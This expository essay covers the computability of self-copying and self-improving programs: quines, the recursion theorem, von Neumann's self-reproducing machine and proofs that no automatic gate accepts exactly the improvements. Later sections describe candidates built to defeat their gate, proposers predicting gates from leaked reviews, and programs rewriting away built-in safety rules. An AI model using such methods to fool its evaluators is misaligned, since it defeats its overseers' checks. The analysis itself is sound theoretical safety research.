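# Why Programs Can Copy Themselves Easily but Cannot Easily Trust Their Own Rewrites

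## Copying, modifying and trusting as three different tasks

A computer program can copy its own text exactly, or modify itself by replacing some or all of that text. Both are old subjects in computability theory, the study of what mechanical procedures can and cannot do. Self-copying is easy because of the recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s. Fenner's *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (2024) explains that the theorem applies to everyday languages such as C and Python as well as to abstract machines. Self-modification is just as easy if the new version doesn't have to meet any standard. It becomes hard when the program must first establish that the new version will serve its goals. Theorems that Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing, Henry Gordon Rice and Martin Löb published between 1931 and 1955 limit how far any mechanical procedure can establish this.

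### One program, three requests

Take a program whose goal is to double whole numbers:

> On input n: set the total to 0. Add 2 to the total, n times. Output the total.

Suppose its owner makes three requests. Print yourself. Change yourself. Change yourself, but only if the result is certain to serve your goal, which is to return 2n for every n. (As written, the program can do nothing but double, so meeting any of the requests means adding a routine to it, and the added lines then belong to the text as well.)

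To print itself, a program has to output one finite string, which anyone can check against the source character by character. Fenner writes a self-printing program R as the single instruction "Output ⟨R⟩", where ⟨R⟩ is R's own description. Programmers call such a program a quine if it reads no input. The recursion theorem explains how R can obtain ⟨R⟩.

Any edit to a program counts as a change, whether it renames "total" to "sum" or replaces a 2 with a 3 so that the program triples its input instead of doubling it.

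Certainty about the result is a different kind of demand. Sometimes it is cheap: if the rewrite is "Output n + n", school algebra shows that it doubles every number. But compare this candidate:

> On input n, output 0 if some even number from 4 to 2n is not the sum of two primes. Otherwise, output n + n.

Nobody would seriously propose this rewrite, since it is far slower than the original, but it shows what the owner has asked for. The candidate doubles every number correctly if and only if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. A billion correct outputs don't guarantee that the next one will be correct. To be certain of the rewrite, the owner would have to be certain about infinitely many runs, which here means being certain that Goldbach's conjecture is true.

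### Text and behaviour

A program is a finite string of symbols, so one can code every program as a natural number e, called its program index. The notation φ_e means the function that program e computes. For example, if a program that doubles its input has index 5207, then φ_5207(4) = 8. The coding works for programs of any size. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply it to whole AI agents, reasoning that a trained model stored together with the code that runs it is still one finite binary string.

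Since programs are numbers, a program can take another program as input. A universal machine is a program that takes an index i and an input x and then runs program i on x. For example, given 5207 and 4, it runs program 5207 on 4 and returns 8. A Python interpreter is an everyday example of a universal machine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* shows in a few lines that a machine that can run every program must be able to run programs that never halt. Let υ(i, x) be the output of the universal machine when it runs program i on input x, and let d(x) = υ(x, x) + 1. A program can compute d, so d has some index j. Then υ(j, j), the output of program j on input j, would have to equal d(j), which is υ(j, j) + 1. No number equals itself plus one, so υ(j, j) has no value, and the run goes on forever. For this reason φ_e is in general a *partial* function, one that may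 lack a value for some inputs. For example, the program "add 1 to n until the result is 0" never stops on input 3, so its function has no value there.

Every computable function has infinitely many programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how to produce them by padding a program with steps that add a number m to the result and then subtract it, and repeating this with other values of m. Padding lengthens the program's text without changing its behaviour. We can find out whether a program's text contains the digit 2 by reading it. But reading the text may not be enough to determine whether the program ever outputs 2, as the Goldbach example suggests, because that depends on the program's behaviour.

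Copying deals only with a program's text, so an exact copy inherits every flaw of the original. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984) presented a C program that produces a self-reproducing program. He noted that it could carry any amount of "excess baggage", which would be reproduced along with the rest, as a comment is in his example. If someone had mistakenly typed "add 3" into the doubling program, every descendant would contain the same error. Every check of copy against original would still succeed, because it compares the two texts with each other and not with what the program was meant to do. Successful copying therefore shows only that the copying routine works.

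### From modification to improvement

Self-modification need not improve a program, or even be intended to. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorts self-changing software into three levels. At the lowest level, programs disguise their code without changing the underlying algorithm, as when viruses evade detection or commercial code resists reverse engineering. At the second level, self-improvement, the software gets better at some task. At the third, recursive self-improvement, it also gets better at improving itself. Software can reach the second level without reaching the third. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there is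 nothing left to gain. The figures are illustrative, but it is plausible that gains could shrink in this way rather than compound.

Calling one program better than another requires a way to score them. Moser and colleagues give each program p a score J(p), and call q a strict improvement over p if J(q) > J(p). Their simplest score, a deliberately crude example, is 1 if the program halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The doubling program scores 0 because it outputs 0 on input 0, so any program that outputs 1 on that input is a strict improvement over it. Their results rely on J depending on φ_p, the function that p computes, and not on the text of p.

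Real goals are harder to score. The doubling loop and "Output n + n" get the same score on this kind of measure, although the second is faster, so measuring speed requires looking at how a program runs as well as what it returns. Yampolskiy adds that for general-purpose software, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to say whether a new version is an improvement. Keeping the behaviour fixed and asking only for shorter text doesn't help much. Every program has a shortest equivalent, but Fenner proves that no single program can find it in every case.

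Even with the yardstick agreed, J(q) > J(p) can be true without anyone having established it, since a random edit can be an improvement by luck. The owner's third request rules out relying on luck, because the decision has to come before the switch. A gate is an automatic procedure that makes this decision. It always halts, and it either accepts or rejects the proposed rewrite. Moser and colleagues note that in current practice the gate may be a suite of tests, an automated reviewer or a reward model (a system trained to score outputs).

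### What it means to trust a successor

An agent here is a program that pursues a goal, and its successor is the program it builds or turns itself into. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in terms of modification. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify it. The definition is relative to a list of possible modifications, since an agent might want to fix its successor's arithmetic but leave its goals alone.

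Under this definition, an agent can copy itself perfectly and still not trust the copy. Demski and colleagues mention the example of causal decision theory, under which an agent picks the act with the best expected causal consequences. In some problems, the theory recommends that the agent switch to another decision theory. An agent built on it could copy itself exactly and would then edit the copy if it could.

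An agent can rarely work out everything its successor will do and approve the list, because an agent that could do so would have little use for a cleverer successor. Following earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, Demski and colleagues require that an agent be able to trust its successor without such predictions, by reasoning more abstractly about the successor's properties. That reasoning could take the form of mathematical proof. According to *tiling agents*, a short entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, trust between agents with the same axioms comes from a formal proof that whatever conclusions the later agents reach will be true. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-rewriting program, also requires a proof that each rewrite is worthwhile before the program makes it.

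### Theories and proofs

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, both explicit enough for a machine to check their use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a machine can therefore decide whether a given finite sequence of formulas is a proof in the theory.

Peano arithmetic is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms govern zero, the step from x to x + 1, addition and multiplication. It also includes induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. Induction lets a short proof cover infinitely many runs. With no repetitions, the doubling loop returns 0, which is 0 + 0. If n repetitions give n + n, one more adds 2 and gives (n + 1) + (n + 1). This proves, without running either program, that the loop and "Output n + n" agree on every input.

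Let T be an agent's base theory, the theory in which it proves things, and assume that T is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic. Formulas and proofs are finite strings, so they too have code numbers, and T can express "p codes a proof of the formula with code x" as a relation between numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses this relation to build the provability statement. For a formula φ, □φ is the arithmetical claim that some number p codes a proof of φ from the axioms of T. (A φ without a subscript is a formula, unrelated to the functions φ_e.) For example, □(1 + 1 = 2) is true because T proves that 1 + 1 = 2.

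T is consistent if it proves no contradiction, which is usually written in arithmetic as ¬□(0 = 1). An agent that acts on proofs needs at least a consistent theory, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that any given rewrite is an improvement.

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger property than consistency. Suppose T is consistent, and add to it the false axiom □(0 = 1), which means that T proves 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the enlarged theory is still consistent. Yet it proves that a program searching for a contradiction in T will eventually halt, and an agent that believed this would wait forever for it to halt. Fenner remarks that mathematicians almost universally believe Peano arithmetic is sound. Expressing soundness inside T takes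 infinitely many statements, because T has no formula that means "is true" for all its own sentences. The soundness schema supplies the statement "if □φ, then φ" for each formula φ.

Even a sound theory leaves some truths unproved, including truths about whether a program meets a goal as ordinary as doubling a number. Another version of the doubling program takes an input n, follows the Goodstein sequence that starts at n until it reaches 0, and then outputs n + n. A Goodstein sequence is a sequence of whole numbers that obeys a fixed rule and typically climbs to enormous values. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0, so the program doubles every number. But his proof used methods beyond Peano arithmetic, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the theorem. Given time, an agent with Peano arithmetic as its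 base theory could confirm the program's answer for any particular n, but it could never prove that the program works for every n.

### Three separate difficulties

An agent faces three separate difficulties in being certain of its rewrites. First, because of undecidability, no test can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Second, by Löb's theorem, a theory T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ" only for formulas φ that it already proves, so an agent reasoning in T cannot establish in general that whatever a successor proves in T is true. Third, even when a proof that a rewrite is good exists, finding it may take more computation than the rewrite would ever save.

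## How a program gets hold of its own text

These difficulties don't affect a program that only has to print itself. The obstacle there seems to be length. The obvious way to print a text in Python is to put it between the quotation marks of `print('')`. Those nine characters are part of the program but not of its output, so the output is always at least nine characters shorter than the program. Adding the missing characters to the quoted text makes the program longer too, so the gap remains. No finite string can contain a complete copy of itself and anything else, so a program can't print itself by storing its whole text and printing that.

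The way round this is to use one piece of text twice, once as instructions and once as data. Ian Finlayson's lecture notes *The Recursion Theorem* explain the idea with an English sentence. A close relative of it is:

> Write these words twice, with quotation marks around the second copy: "Write these words twice, with quotation marks around the second copy:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes the quoted words once without quotation marks and once with them, which reproduces the whole line. The quoted words are only half of the line, and writing them a second time produces the other half.

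### A two-line program that prints itself

The University of Waterloo's lecture notes *Recursion Theorem* give a Python quine that works in the same way:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a string under the name s. Python reads the two characters `\n` as a single line break, so the stored string has 20 characters. The second line uses Python's formatting operator, `%`, which takes a template on its left and a value on its right. The operator copies the template but replaces `%r` with the value as a programmer would type it, with quotation marks around it and `\n` for a line break. It also replaces `%%` with a single `%`. Here the template and the value are both s.

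| Piece of the template | What Python prints | Characters printed |
|---|---|---|
| `s = ` | `s = ` | 4 |
| `%r` | `'s = %r\nprint(s %% s)'` | 23 |
| line break | line break | 1 |
| `print(s ` | `print(s ` | 8 |
| `%%` | `%` | 1 |
| ` s)` | ` s)` | 3 |

The first 27 characters of the output are the program's first line, followed by a line break and the 12 characters of the second line. The print instruction adds a line break at the end, as most text editors do when they save a file, so the output matches the source file.

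The string s contains the two characters `%r` where a copy of itself would go, and the program fills in that copy when it runs. The programmer has to write everything else twice. Any instruction added to the second line also has to be added to s, or the output will no longer match the source.

In practice, a program can usually get its text by opening its own source file, but it then relies on the operating system to store and retrieve that text. The quine needs only a Python interpreter.

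### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann took up the same problem in machinery in the late 1940s, when he asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself from loose parts. Arthur Burks edited von Neumann's lectures and an unfinished manuscript on the question as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). In the lectures, the machine floats in a container with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts: girders, muscles that contract, organs that weld or cut, and switches that pass signals. In the manuscript, the machine occupies a grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states.

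On the grid, von Neumann's description of a machine lists the position and dimensions of the rectangle the machine occupies and the state of every cell in it, with a comma between entries. A 10-by-10 machine has only 100 cells, but its description takes up at least 212, so the machine can't hold its own description.

Von Neumann presented his solution in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. The machine has three parts, A, B and C, and carries a tape. Let ⟨X⟩ stand for a tape that describes a machine X. The constructor, A, takes a tape ⟨X⟩ and builds X from the loose parts. The copier, B, duplicates any tape without interpreting it. The controller, C, switches A and B on and off. In the version that he gave in his later lectures, A uses up the tape it reads, and one reproduction goes as follows:

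1. The machine A+B+C starts with one tape, ⟨A+B+C⟩. C switches on B, which turns this tape into two identical ones.
2. C switches on A, which reads one of the tapes, builds a second A+B+C, and uses up that tape in the process.
3. C attaches the remaining tape to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

The new machine has everything it needs to reproduce, but the parent can't reproduce again because it has lost its tape. Burks notes that if B makes three copies instead of two, the parent can keep one, so both machines can go on reproducing.

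A treats the tape as instructions and B treats it as data, just as the Python program uses s first as a template and then as the value to insert. The tape describes only A, B and C. It doesn't need to describe itself, because B copies it for the offspring. Von Neumann called this copying "the decisive step".

He also answered the suspicion that the design is circular. A, B and C work the same way whatever machine the tape describes, so an engineer can finish designing all three before writing the tape that describes them.

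Von Neumann's machine copies itself using a description on a tape. He objected to having it inspect its own body instead, because inspecting a part means stimulating it and observing the reaction. In a working machine, the stimulus might spread and change other parts before the copier reached them. A tape stays as it is while the copier reads it. He also thought it very likely that any general method of copying machines without a description would run into logical paradoxes, but he didn't prove this.

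### Mutation and critical size

Von Neumann then added a fourth part, D, which could be any machine. If the tape describes A+B+C+D, the offspring is A+B+C+D with its own copy of the tape, so D passes from one generation to the next.

Suppose D is a machine version of the doubling program, and the tape stores the number D keeps adding, 2, in binary as 10. Von Neumann's tape is a chain of rigid pieces, with a side piece attached for each 1 and nothing attached for each 0. If a stray piece sticks to the chain where the 0 is, 10 becomes 11, which is binary for 3. The parent goes on doubling, but its offspring and every later generation triple, because B copies the altered tape as accurately as it copied the original. If the accident had happened to D instead of the tape, the parent would have malfunctioned but its offspring would have been normal.

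Von Neumann compared these accidents to genetic mutations. Damage to A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing properly. An error in the tape's description of A, B or C produces sterile offspring, but if the error is in the description of D, the offspring can still reproduce and pass the change on. He expected most random changes to be lethal.

This design led von Neumann to propose that machines have a critical size. Below it, "the process of synthesis is degenerative", and each machine builds something simpler than itself, as a machine tool does. Above it, a machine can build others that are as complex as itself or more so, which would explain how living things descended from much simpler ancestors. He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate. He also had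 no way of measuring complexity, and described it only as "the potentiality to do things".

Machines above the critical size can have more complex offspring because A can build any machine for which it has a tape, and the tape can be long enough to describe a machine far larger than A. But A doesn't compare what it builds with the parent or with any goal. It builds a tripling machine from the altered tape just as it builds a doubling machine from the correct one. Being above the critical size therefore removes a limit on what a machine can build but gives no reason to trust the result.

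In the manuscript, von Neumann also asked whether machines could build increasingly efficient machines. He said the question needed a clearer definition of "efficiency" before he could answer it as he had answered the one about self-reproduction. He mentioned natural selection as a possible mechanism, but selection acts on machines that already exist, so it can't be used to approve one in advance. In the discussion after his 1948 lecture, he considered having a second machine watch the first and correct its errors. But he said that nothing would then check the second machine, and that adding a third or a fourth would still leave the last one unchecked.

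### The recursion theorem

The Python quine and von Neumann's machine are two particular designs. Kleene's recursion theorem is the general result that, for any task a program can carry out on a text, there is a program that carries out that task on its own text.

The proof needs one tool, the s-m-n theorem, which is about fixing one of a program's inputs in advance. Take a program p that reads two numbers, q and r, and multiplies them. To fix q at 2, write a new program: "On input r, run p on 2 and r." This is another doubling program. By the s-m-n theorem, a single computable function s can do this for every program p and every value q:

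> φ_s(p,q)(r) = φ_p(q, r)

The function s only assembles a text and never runs p, so it halts even if p would run forever. (The letters m and n refer to the general version, which fixes m inputs and leaves n open.) Moss, in *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, writes out s in full for a small language with two symbols and five kinds of instruction. The program that s produces there moves r out of the way, writes q in its place, and then continues with the text of p.

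Now let f be any computable transformation of programs. It takes the text of a program, always halts, and returns the text of a program. The recursion theorem guarantees that there is some program e with

> φ_e = φ_f(e)

The equation means that on each input, e and its transformed version f(e) either give the same output or both give none. Their texts may be completely different. If f only renames variables, every program satisfies the equation. If f(x) is the program "run x, then add 1 to its output", e can be a program that never halts, because then f(e) never gives an output either.

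The proof constructs e directly. For each program x, let d(x) be the text of this program:

> On input y: run program x on input x. If it halts, treat its output as a program and run that program on y.

The function d takes x and produces the text of a program that computes φ_x(x) and then runs the result. By the s-m-n theorem, d is computable and always halts, since it only inserts x into a fixed template.

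Next, combine the two transformations by applying d first and then f. The combination is computable too, so some program v carries it out: φ_v(x) = f(d(x)) for every x. Let e = d(v). By the definition of d, running e means running v on v and then running whatever program comes out. What comes out is f(d(v)), which is f(e). So running e amounts to running f(e):

> φ_e = φ_d(v) = φ_φ_v(v) = φ_f(d(v)) = φ_f(e)

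Both f and d have to halt on every input, because otherwise v might run forever on v and never produce a program to run. The construction uses the same trick as the quine, since v is both the program and its input. It is also mechanical. Fenner shows that a single program can carry it out for every task. That program takes a program that performs the task as input and returns the self-referring version.

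### Programs that work on their own text

An Ohio State University handout, *What is the Recursion Theorem?*, derives a second form of the theorem, which is more convenient for writing programs. Take any program p with two inputs, and let f(x) = s(p, x), the program that runs p with its first input fixed at x. The recursion theorem then gives a program e with

> φ_e(r) = φ_s(p,e)(r) = φ_p(e, r)

So a programmer can write p as if someone will supply the program's own text as the first input. The program e does the same job without that input. Fenner points out that e doesn't have its text when it starts, but computes it during the first part of its run.

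To get a quine, let p ignore r and output its first input. Then φ_e(r) = e for every r, so e prints itself.

To get a program that counts its own characters, let p output the length of its first input. In Python, a small change to the earlier quine is enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

This prints 50, the number of characters in the two lines, including the line break between them. The program `print(8)` also prints its own length, but only because somebody counted the characters beforehand. The two-line program counts them when it runs. Replacing `len` in both places with any other computation on text gives a program that performs that computation on its own text.

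Fenner's proof that no program can always find the shortest equivalent of a given program relies on a program of this kind. If one could, another program could use it to list infinitely many programs, each the shortest for its job. Let R be a program that computes its own length, goes through the list until it finds a program longer than R, and runs that program. R then does the same job as the listed program but is shorter, which is a contradiction.

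To get a program that simulates itself, let p run its first input as a program on input r for T steps and output a record of those steps. Then e outputs a record of its own first T steps. It always halts because T is finite, but the record never covers the whole run, because recording T steps takes more than T steps. Increasing T makes both the record and the run longer.

Removing the limit doesn't help. One of Fenner's exercises gives the program R as "On input w: run R on input w." The recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, but running R on w starts another run of R on w, which starts another, and none of them finishes.

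### What the text leaves out

The recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain its own text and perform any computation on it that a program could perform on any other text. It can copy the text, measure it, search it, edit it, or run it for a million steps. The theorem doesn't give the program any information about its behaviour over an unlimited run.

Moss's online chapter *The Recursion Theorem* uses the Collatz procedure as an example. The procedure takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. A program can count the steps by running itself on the next number and adding 1 to the result, and the recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The Collatz conjecture is that this program halts for every starting number, and the program's ability to print its own text does not help settle it.

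The theorem also doesn't provide a standard of improvement. John Case's web page *Machine Self-Reference* describes a robot with a transparent front, standing before a mirror and a board. The robot sees its whole mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board. Because the copy is outside the robot, it doesn't have to contain a further copy. Case writes that the robot then does "whatever was built into it" with this complete self-description.

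The doubling program with the mistyped "add 3" is in the same position. It can read its own text, but it has nothing to compare the text with unless someone has also given it the goal of doubling. Even then, checking that the text meets the goal for every input is the problem of certainty again, and access to the text doesn't solve it. That access even lets a program defeat a checker, by getting the checker's result for its own text and doing the opposite.

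### Is self-access a threshold for self-improvement?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give self-access a much larger role. They propose that self-improving AI has a threshold like von Neumann's critical size, and that this threshold is "introspection", a system's ability to simulate its own operation. They take the term from Nigel Cutland's name for a program that simulates itself for a limited time.

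In this model, a program reads its own text and simulates itself for at most T steps. An evaluator, V, then assesses the record of the simulation, and a modifier, M, uses the assessment to produce a new text, which becomes the next program.

Zhang and colleagues state the threshold idea in two versions. Informally, they suggest that AI systems below a critical level of self-modelling accumulate errors or stop improving, while those at or above it make real gains with every round. Their more cautious "Introspection Threshold Conjecture" holds that, within their formal model, a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with the introspective design. They add that this alone doesn't guarantee better performance. The paper proves less than either version might suggest.

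One of its theorems is that an introspective program can turn itself into any text. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all possible strings, from shorter to longer, until it reaches the desired text. These texts include every worse program and every broken one. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for all introspective programs, which is too strong, because a program whose modifier leaves the text unchanged fits their definition and never becomes anything else. The proof does establish that the design allows any change, given a suitable evaluator and modifier.

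Being part of a program's own text gives a safety rule no special protection, since a program that can write any text can write a version of itself without the rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rule meant to hold unconditionally must be enforced from outside, somewhere the program can't write.

Another theorem is meant to show that the introspective design is necessary. Suppose a system can make any edit to any part of its text and receives none of that text from outside. Then it can make the empty edit, which means reproducing its whole text unchanged. Since the text can't contain a full copy of itself, the system must store a description and expand it, as a quine does. This argument is reasonable for systems that can edit themselves without restriction, but a program can improve without that ability. A program that only adjusts one stored number can get better at its task without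 being able to print itself. A program can also improve without a built-in description. The optimising compiler in Yampolskiy's example can work on its own source code because somebody gives it the file. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system with such help doesn't need the introspective design, but they don't count its modifications as autonomous.

The step from self-simulation to self-improvement also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues apply the equation φ_e = φ_f(e) to the transformation that turns a program into its modified version, which gives them a program that behaves the same way as its modified version. If a program's score depends only on the function it computes, as it does in their proof that no procedure can recognise every improvement, the two versions get the same score and the modification achieves nothing. They need a program that *outputs* its modified version. The second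 form of the recursion theorem provides one if p computes the modified version of its first input. This repair is easy, but it guarantees only that the program will produce some new text. Whether that text is better depends on V and M.

Zhang and colleagues connect their design to a real standard of improvement by proving it equivalent to the Gödel machine, which also stores a description of itself. For the proof, they replace V with a proof checker and M with a search for proofs, and they supply axioms and a utility measure from outside. The rewrites are improvements because of these additions, none of which the recursion theorem provides.

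The formal threshold is also very low. The Python quine obtains its complete text in two lines. With a few more, it could simulate itself for a hundred steps, accept any result, and add a meaningless comment to its text. It would then satisfy the definition of an introspective program, and it could repeat the cycle forever, growing longer without improving. Von Neumann's estimate of millions of parts doesn't conflict with this, because his machine had to build its own hardware, while the quine relies on an existing interpreter and computer. Any threshold that matters for improvement must depend on how well a system can predict the effects of its changes. That is closer to what Zhang and colleagues describe informally, but their theorems don't measure this ability.

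For large language models, the evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues ran no experiments, but reviewed other people's studies and concluded that current models show only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge. The results of those studies conflict. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict the first one's behaviour. Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no sign of such privileged access. Zhang and colleagues also note that a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are far too large to fit in the text it can process at once. They think current models fall short of the threshold, but describe this as a judgement about architecture that doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

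They also cite the fact that models asked to revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds. A lack of introspection could explain this, but so could unreliable feedback. Model collapse, the loss of quality that occurs when models train on earlier models' output, could also stall progress. Zhang and colleagues write that this would affect "even a theoretically perfect self-model". If so, a system could have complete access to its own workings and still get worse from one generation to the next.

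## Why no automatic check accepts exactly the improvements

The recursion theorem lets a program print its own text. It also lets a program run the gate that is checking it and then behave so that the gate's result is wrong. Moser and colleagues use this to prove that every gate makes mistakes. They also wrote their main proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The gate is a function V(p, q) that outputs 1 to accept replacing program p with program q, and 0 to reject it. As before, the score J(p) is 1 if p halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate is *sound* if it accepts only strict improvements, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

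Running p and q on input 0 and comparing the results doesn't achieve both, because q may run forever and a gate has to halt. Suppose the gate stops each run after a million steps and counts an unfinished program as a failure. If p is the doubling program, which quickly outputs 0 on input 0, this gate never accepts a bad candidate, but it rejects a candidate that would output 1 after two million steps. The theorem also covers better gates, such as one that also reads the candidate's text and tries to work out what its loops do.

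### A candidate that contradicts its verdict

Let p be the doubling program, so J(p) = 0. For any gate V, consider this candidate q:

> On input 0: compute V(p, q). If the result is 1, output 0. If the result is 0, output 1.

The programmer writes the texts of V and p into q, and the recursion theorem supplies q's own text.

V always halts, so it either accepts or rejects q. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0, so V has accepted a program no better than p and is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1, so V has rejected an improvement and is not complete. Therefore no gate is both sound and complete.

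The program q halts and gives a definite output, so it isn't paradoxical. Anyone can run V and work out q's score from the verdict. For example, the million-step gate runs q for a million steps, but q spends those steps running the gate, which is simulating q. When the time is up, q hasn't finished, so the gate rejects it. A little later, q's own run of the gate ends in the same rejection, and q outputs 1.

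The proof needs V to halt. Consider a procedure that runs the candidate with no time limit and accepts as soon as the candidate outputs 1. Given the q built from this procedure, it runs q, which runs the procedure, which runs q, and so on forever. Then q never outputs anything and scores 0, so the procedure is correct not to accept it. But the procedure never rejects q either, and an owner waiting for an answer can't tell whether one will come.

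Moser and colleagues show that the proof still works if J is replaced by any other score that depends only on the function a program computes, provided that some program scores higher than another. The score could be an agent's average reward in a game or its success rate on a set of tasks. The candidate runs the gate, then behaves like the lower-scoring program if the gate accepts it and like the higher-scoring one if the gate rejects it.

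### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, proved in the early 1950s, applies to any property that depends only on the function a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. It says that no program can always halt and correctly decide which programs have such a property. Once p is fixed, "q is a strict improvement over p" is such a property of q, so Moser and colleagues describe their result about gates as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem directly to the property of reaching a given level of performance.

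The usual proof of Rice's theorem relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program halts on a given input. Turing proved that no program solves it in every case. Suppose a program D could always tell whether a program outputs 1 on input 0. To find out whether program a halts on input i, we could give D the program "Run a on i, then output 1". This program outputs 1 exactly when a halts on i, so D would solve the halting problem.

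This argument proves that D can't exist, but it doesn't produce a program that a given gate gets wrong. The construction of q produces one for any gate whose text is available. The same construction also proves Rice's theorem, so the difference is between the two proofs. Moser and colleagues see q as a formal version of evaluator hacking, in which a system learns what a reviewer or reward model accepts and exploits it. The comparison fits only partly, because exploiting a reward model means getting bad work accepted, while q makes the gate wrong whether it accepts or rejects.

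### Searching for a single improvement

An owner might settle for an automatic procedure that finds one improvement in a list of proposals, if the list contains any, rather than one that judges every candidate correctly. Moser and colleagues call such a procedure a searcher. It receives p and the text of the program that generates the list, and it always halts. It must return an improvement from the list if there is one, and otherwise report that it found none.

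Their second theorem is that no searcher can do this for every list. Let the first proposal be a program c, and let all the others be copies of p. The program c runs the searcher on this list. If the searcher returns c, c outputs 0; otherwise, c outputs 1. The recursion theorem again makes the self-reference possible, because the program that generates the list can write its own text into c.

If the searcher returns c, then c scores 0 and is not an improvement. If it doesn't return c, then c scores 1, so the list does contain an improvement. The searcher has then either reported "none" or returned a copy of p, and both are wrong. The searcher fails in this way even if it can read the generator's text.

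### Randomness, secrecy and memory

Real gates are often more complicated than V. For example, a gate might toss coins, so that its verdict on a candidate can't be predicted with certainty. Suppose that such a gate always halts and gives the right answer for every pair with probability at least 2/3. It has only finitely many possible runs for each pair, so a deterministic program can go through them all, calculate the probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is at least 1/2. If the gate tosses three coins and accepts after six of the eight possible sequences, the program accepts. This program would be right for every pair, which the first theorem rules out.

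Keeping the gate's text secret is a useful defence against an outsider, who then cannot build q. But q still exists, so the gate is still not both sound and complete. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. Moser and colleagues point out that a proposer can learn to predict a gate from its past decisions or from leaked reviews.

Giving the gate a memory of earlier proposals doesn't help either. It may then judge the same pair differently at different times, but in each state of its memory it behaves as one fixed gate, and it fails on some candidate. Nor does it help to divide the job among several programs, because a single program can simulate all of them.

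### What time limits restore

Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by changing the score. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p halts on input 0 *within T steps* and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Anyone can calculate this score by running p for T steps. If the number of proposals and the time to generate each one are limited, a searcher can score p and all the proposals, then return the first proposal that beats p. With 1,000 steps for each run, ten proposals and 500 steps to generate each, it simulates at most 16,000 steps. Within those limits, it returns an improvement as measured by J_T whenever the proposals include one, and otherwise returns none of them.

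The self-referring candidate c now can't finish within 1,000 steps, because it begins by running the searcher, which itself spends 1,000 steps simulating c. So J_T(c) = 0. The searcher finds nothing better than p and reports "none", which is correct for J_T. But when c's own run of the searcher ends, c outputs 1, so its true score J(c) is 1. The searcher has missed a real improvement that J_T doesn't count.

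The limits can depend on the programs under review, as long as the searcher can calculate them before it starts.

Even if a check covers only a candidate's first T steps, there is no general shortcut that replaces running it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, study checkers that may answer "don't know" but are never wrong. Consider a program that runs such a checker on whether the program itself will still be running after T steps. If the checker answers "yes", the program halts. Otherwise it runs forever. A quick "yes" would be wrong because the program would halt before T steps, and a "no" would be wrong because the program would never halt. The checker therefore has to take about T steps or answer "don't know".

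### Accepted updates that lower the true score

A searcher that is perfect for J_T can still approve a series of updates that makes a program worse. Moser and colleagues show this with programs that face several tasks. For example, a program might face six tasks, numbered 0 to 5, and solve a task by outputting 1 on it. The true score counts all the solved tasks, while the measured score counts only those solved within T steps.

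The first version waits for T + 1 steps on every task and then solves it. Each update makes one task fast and gives up another:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | 0 to 5 | none | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 0 | 1 to 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 0 to 2 | none | 3 to 5 | 3 | 3 |

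A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts all three updates, and the program ends up solving half as many tasks as at the start. The gate misses this loss because it falls outside the time limit. No self-reference or deception is involved. The loss may not matter to an owner who prefers three quick answers to six slow ones, but then the true score should have rewarded speed.

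Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss. It is an open question how fast a program could drift if its proposer adapted to the schedule of these checks.

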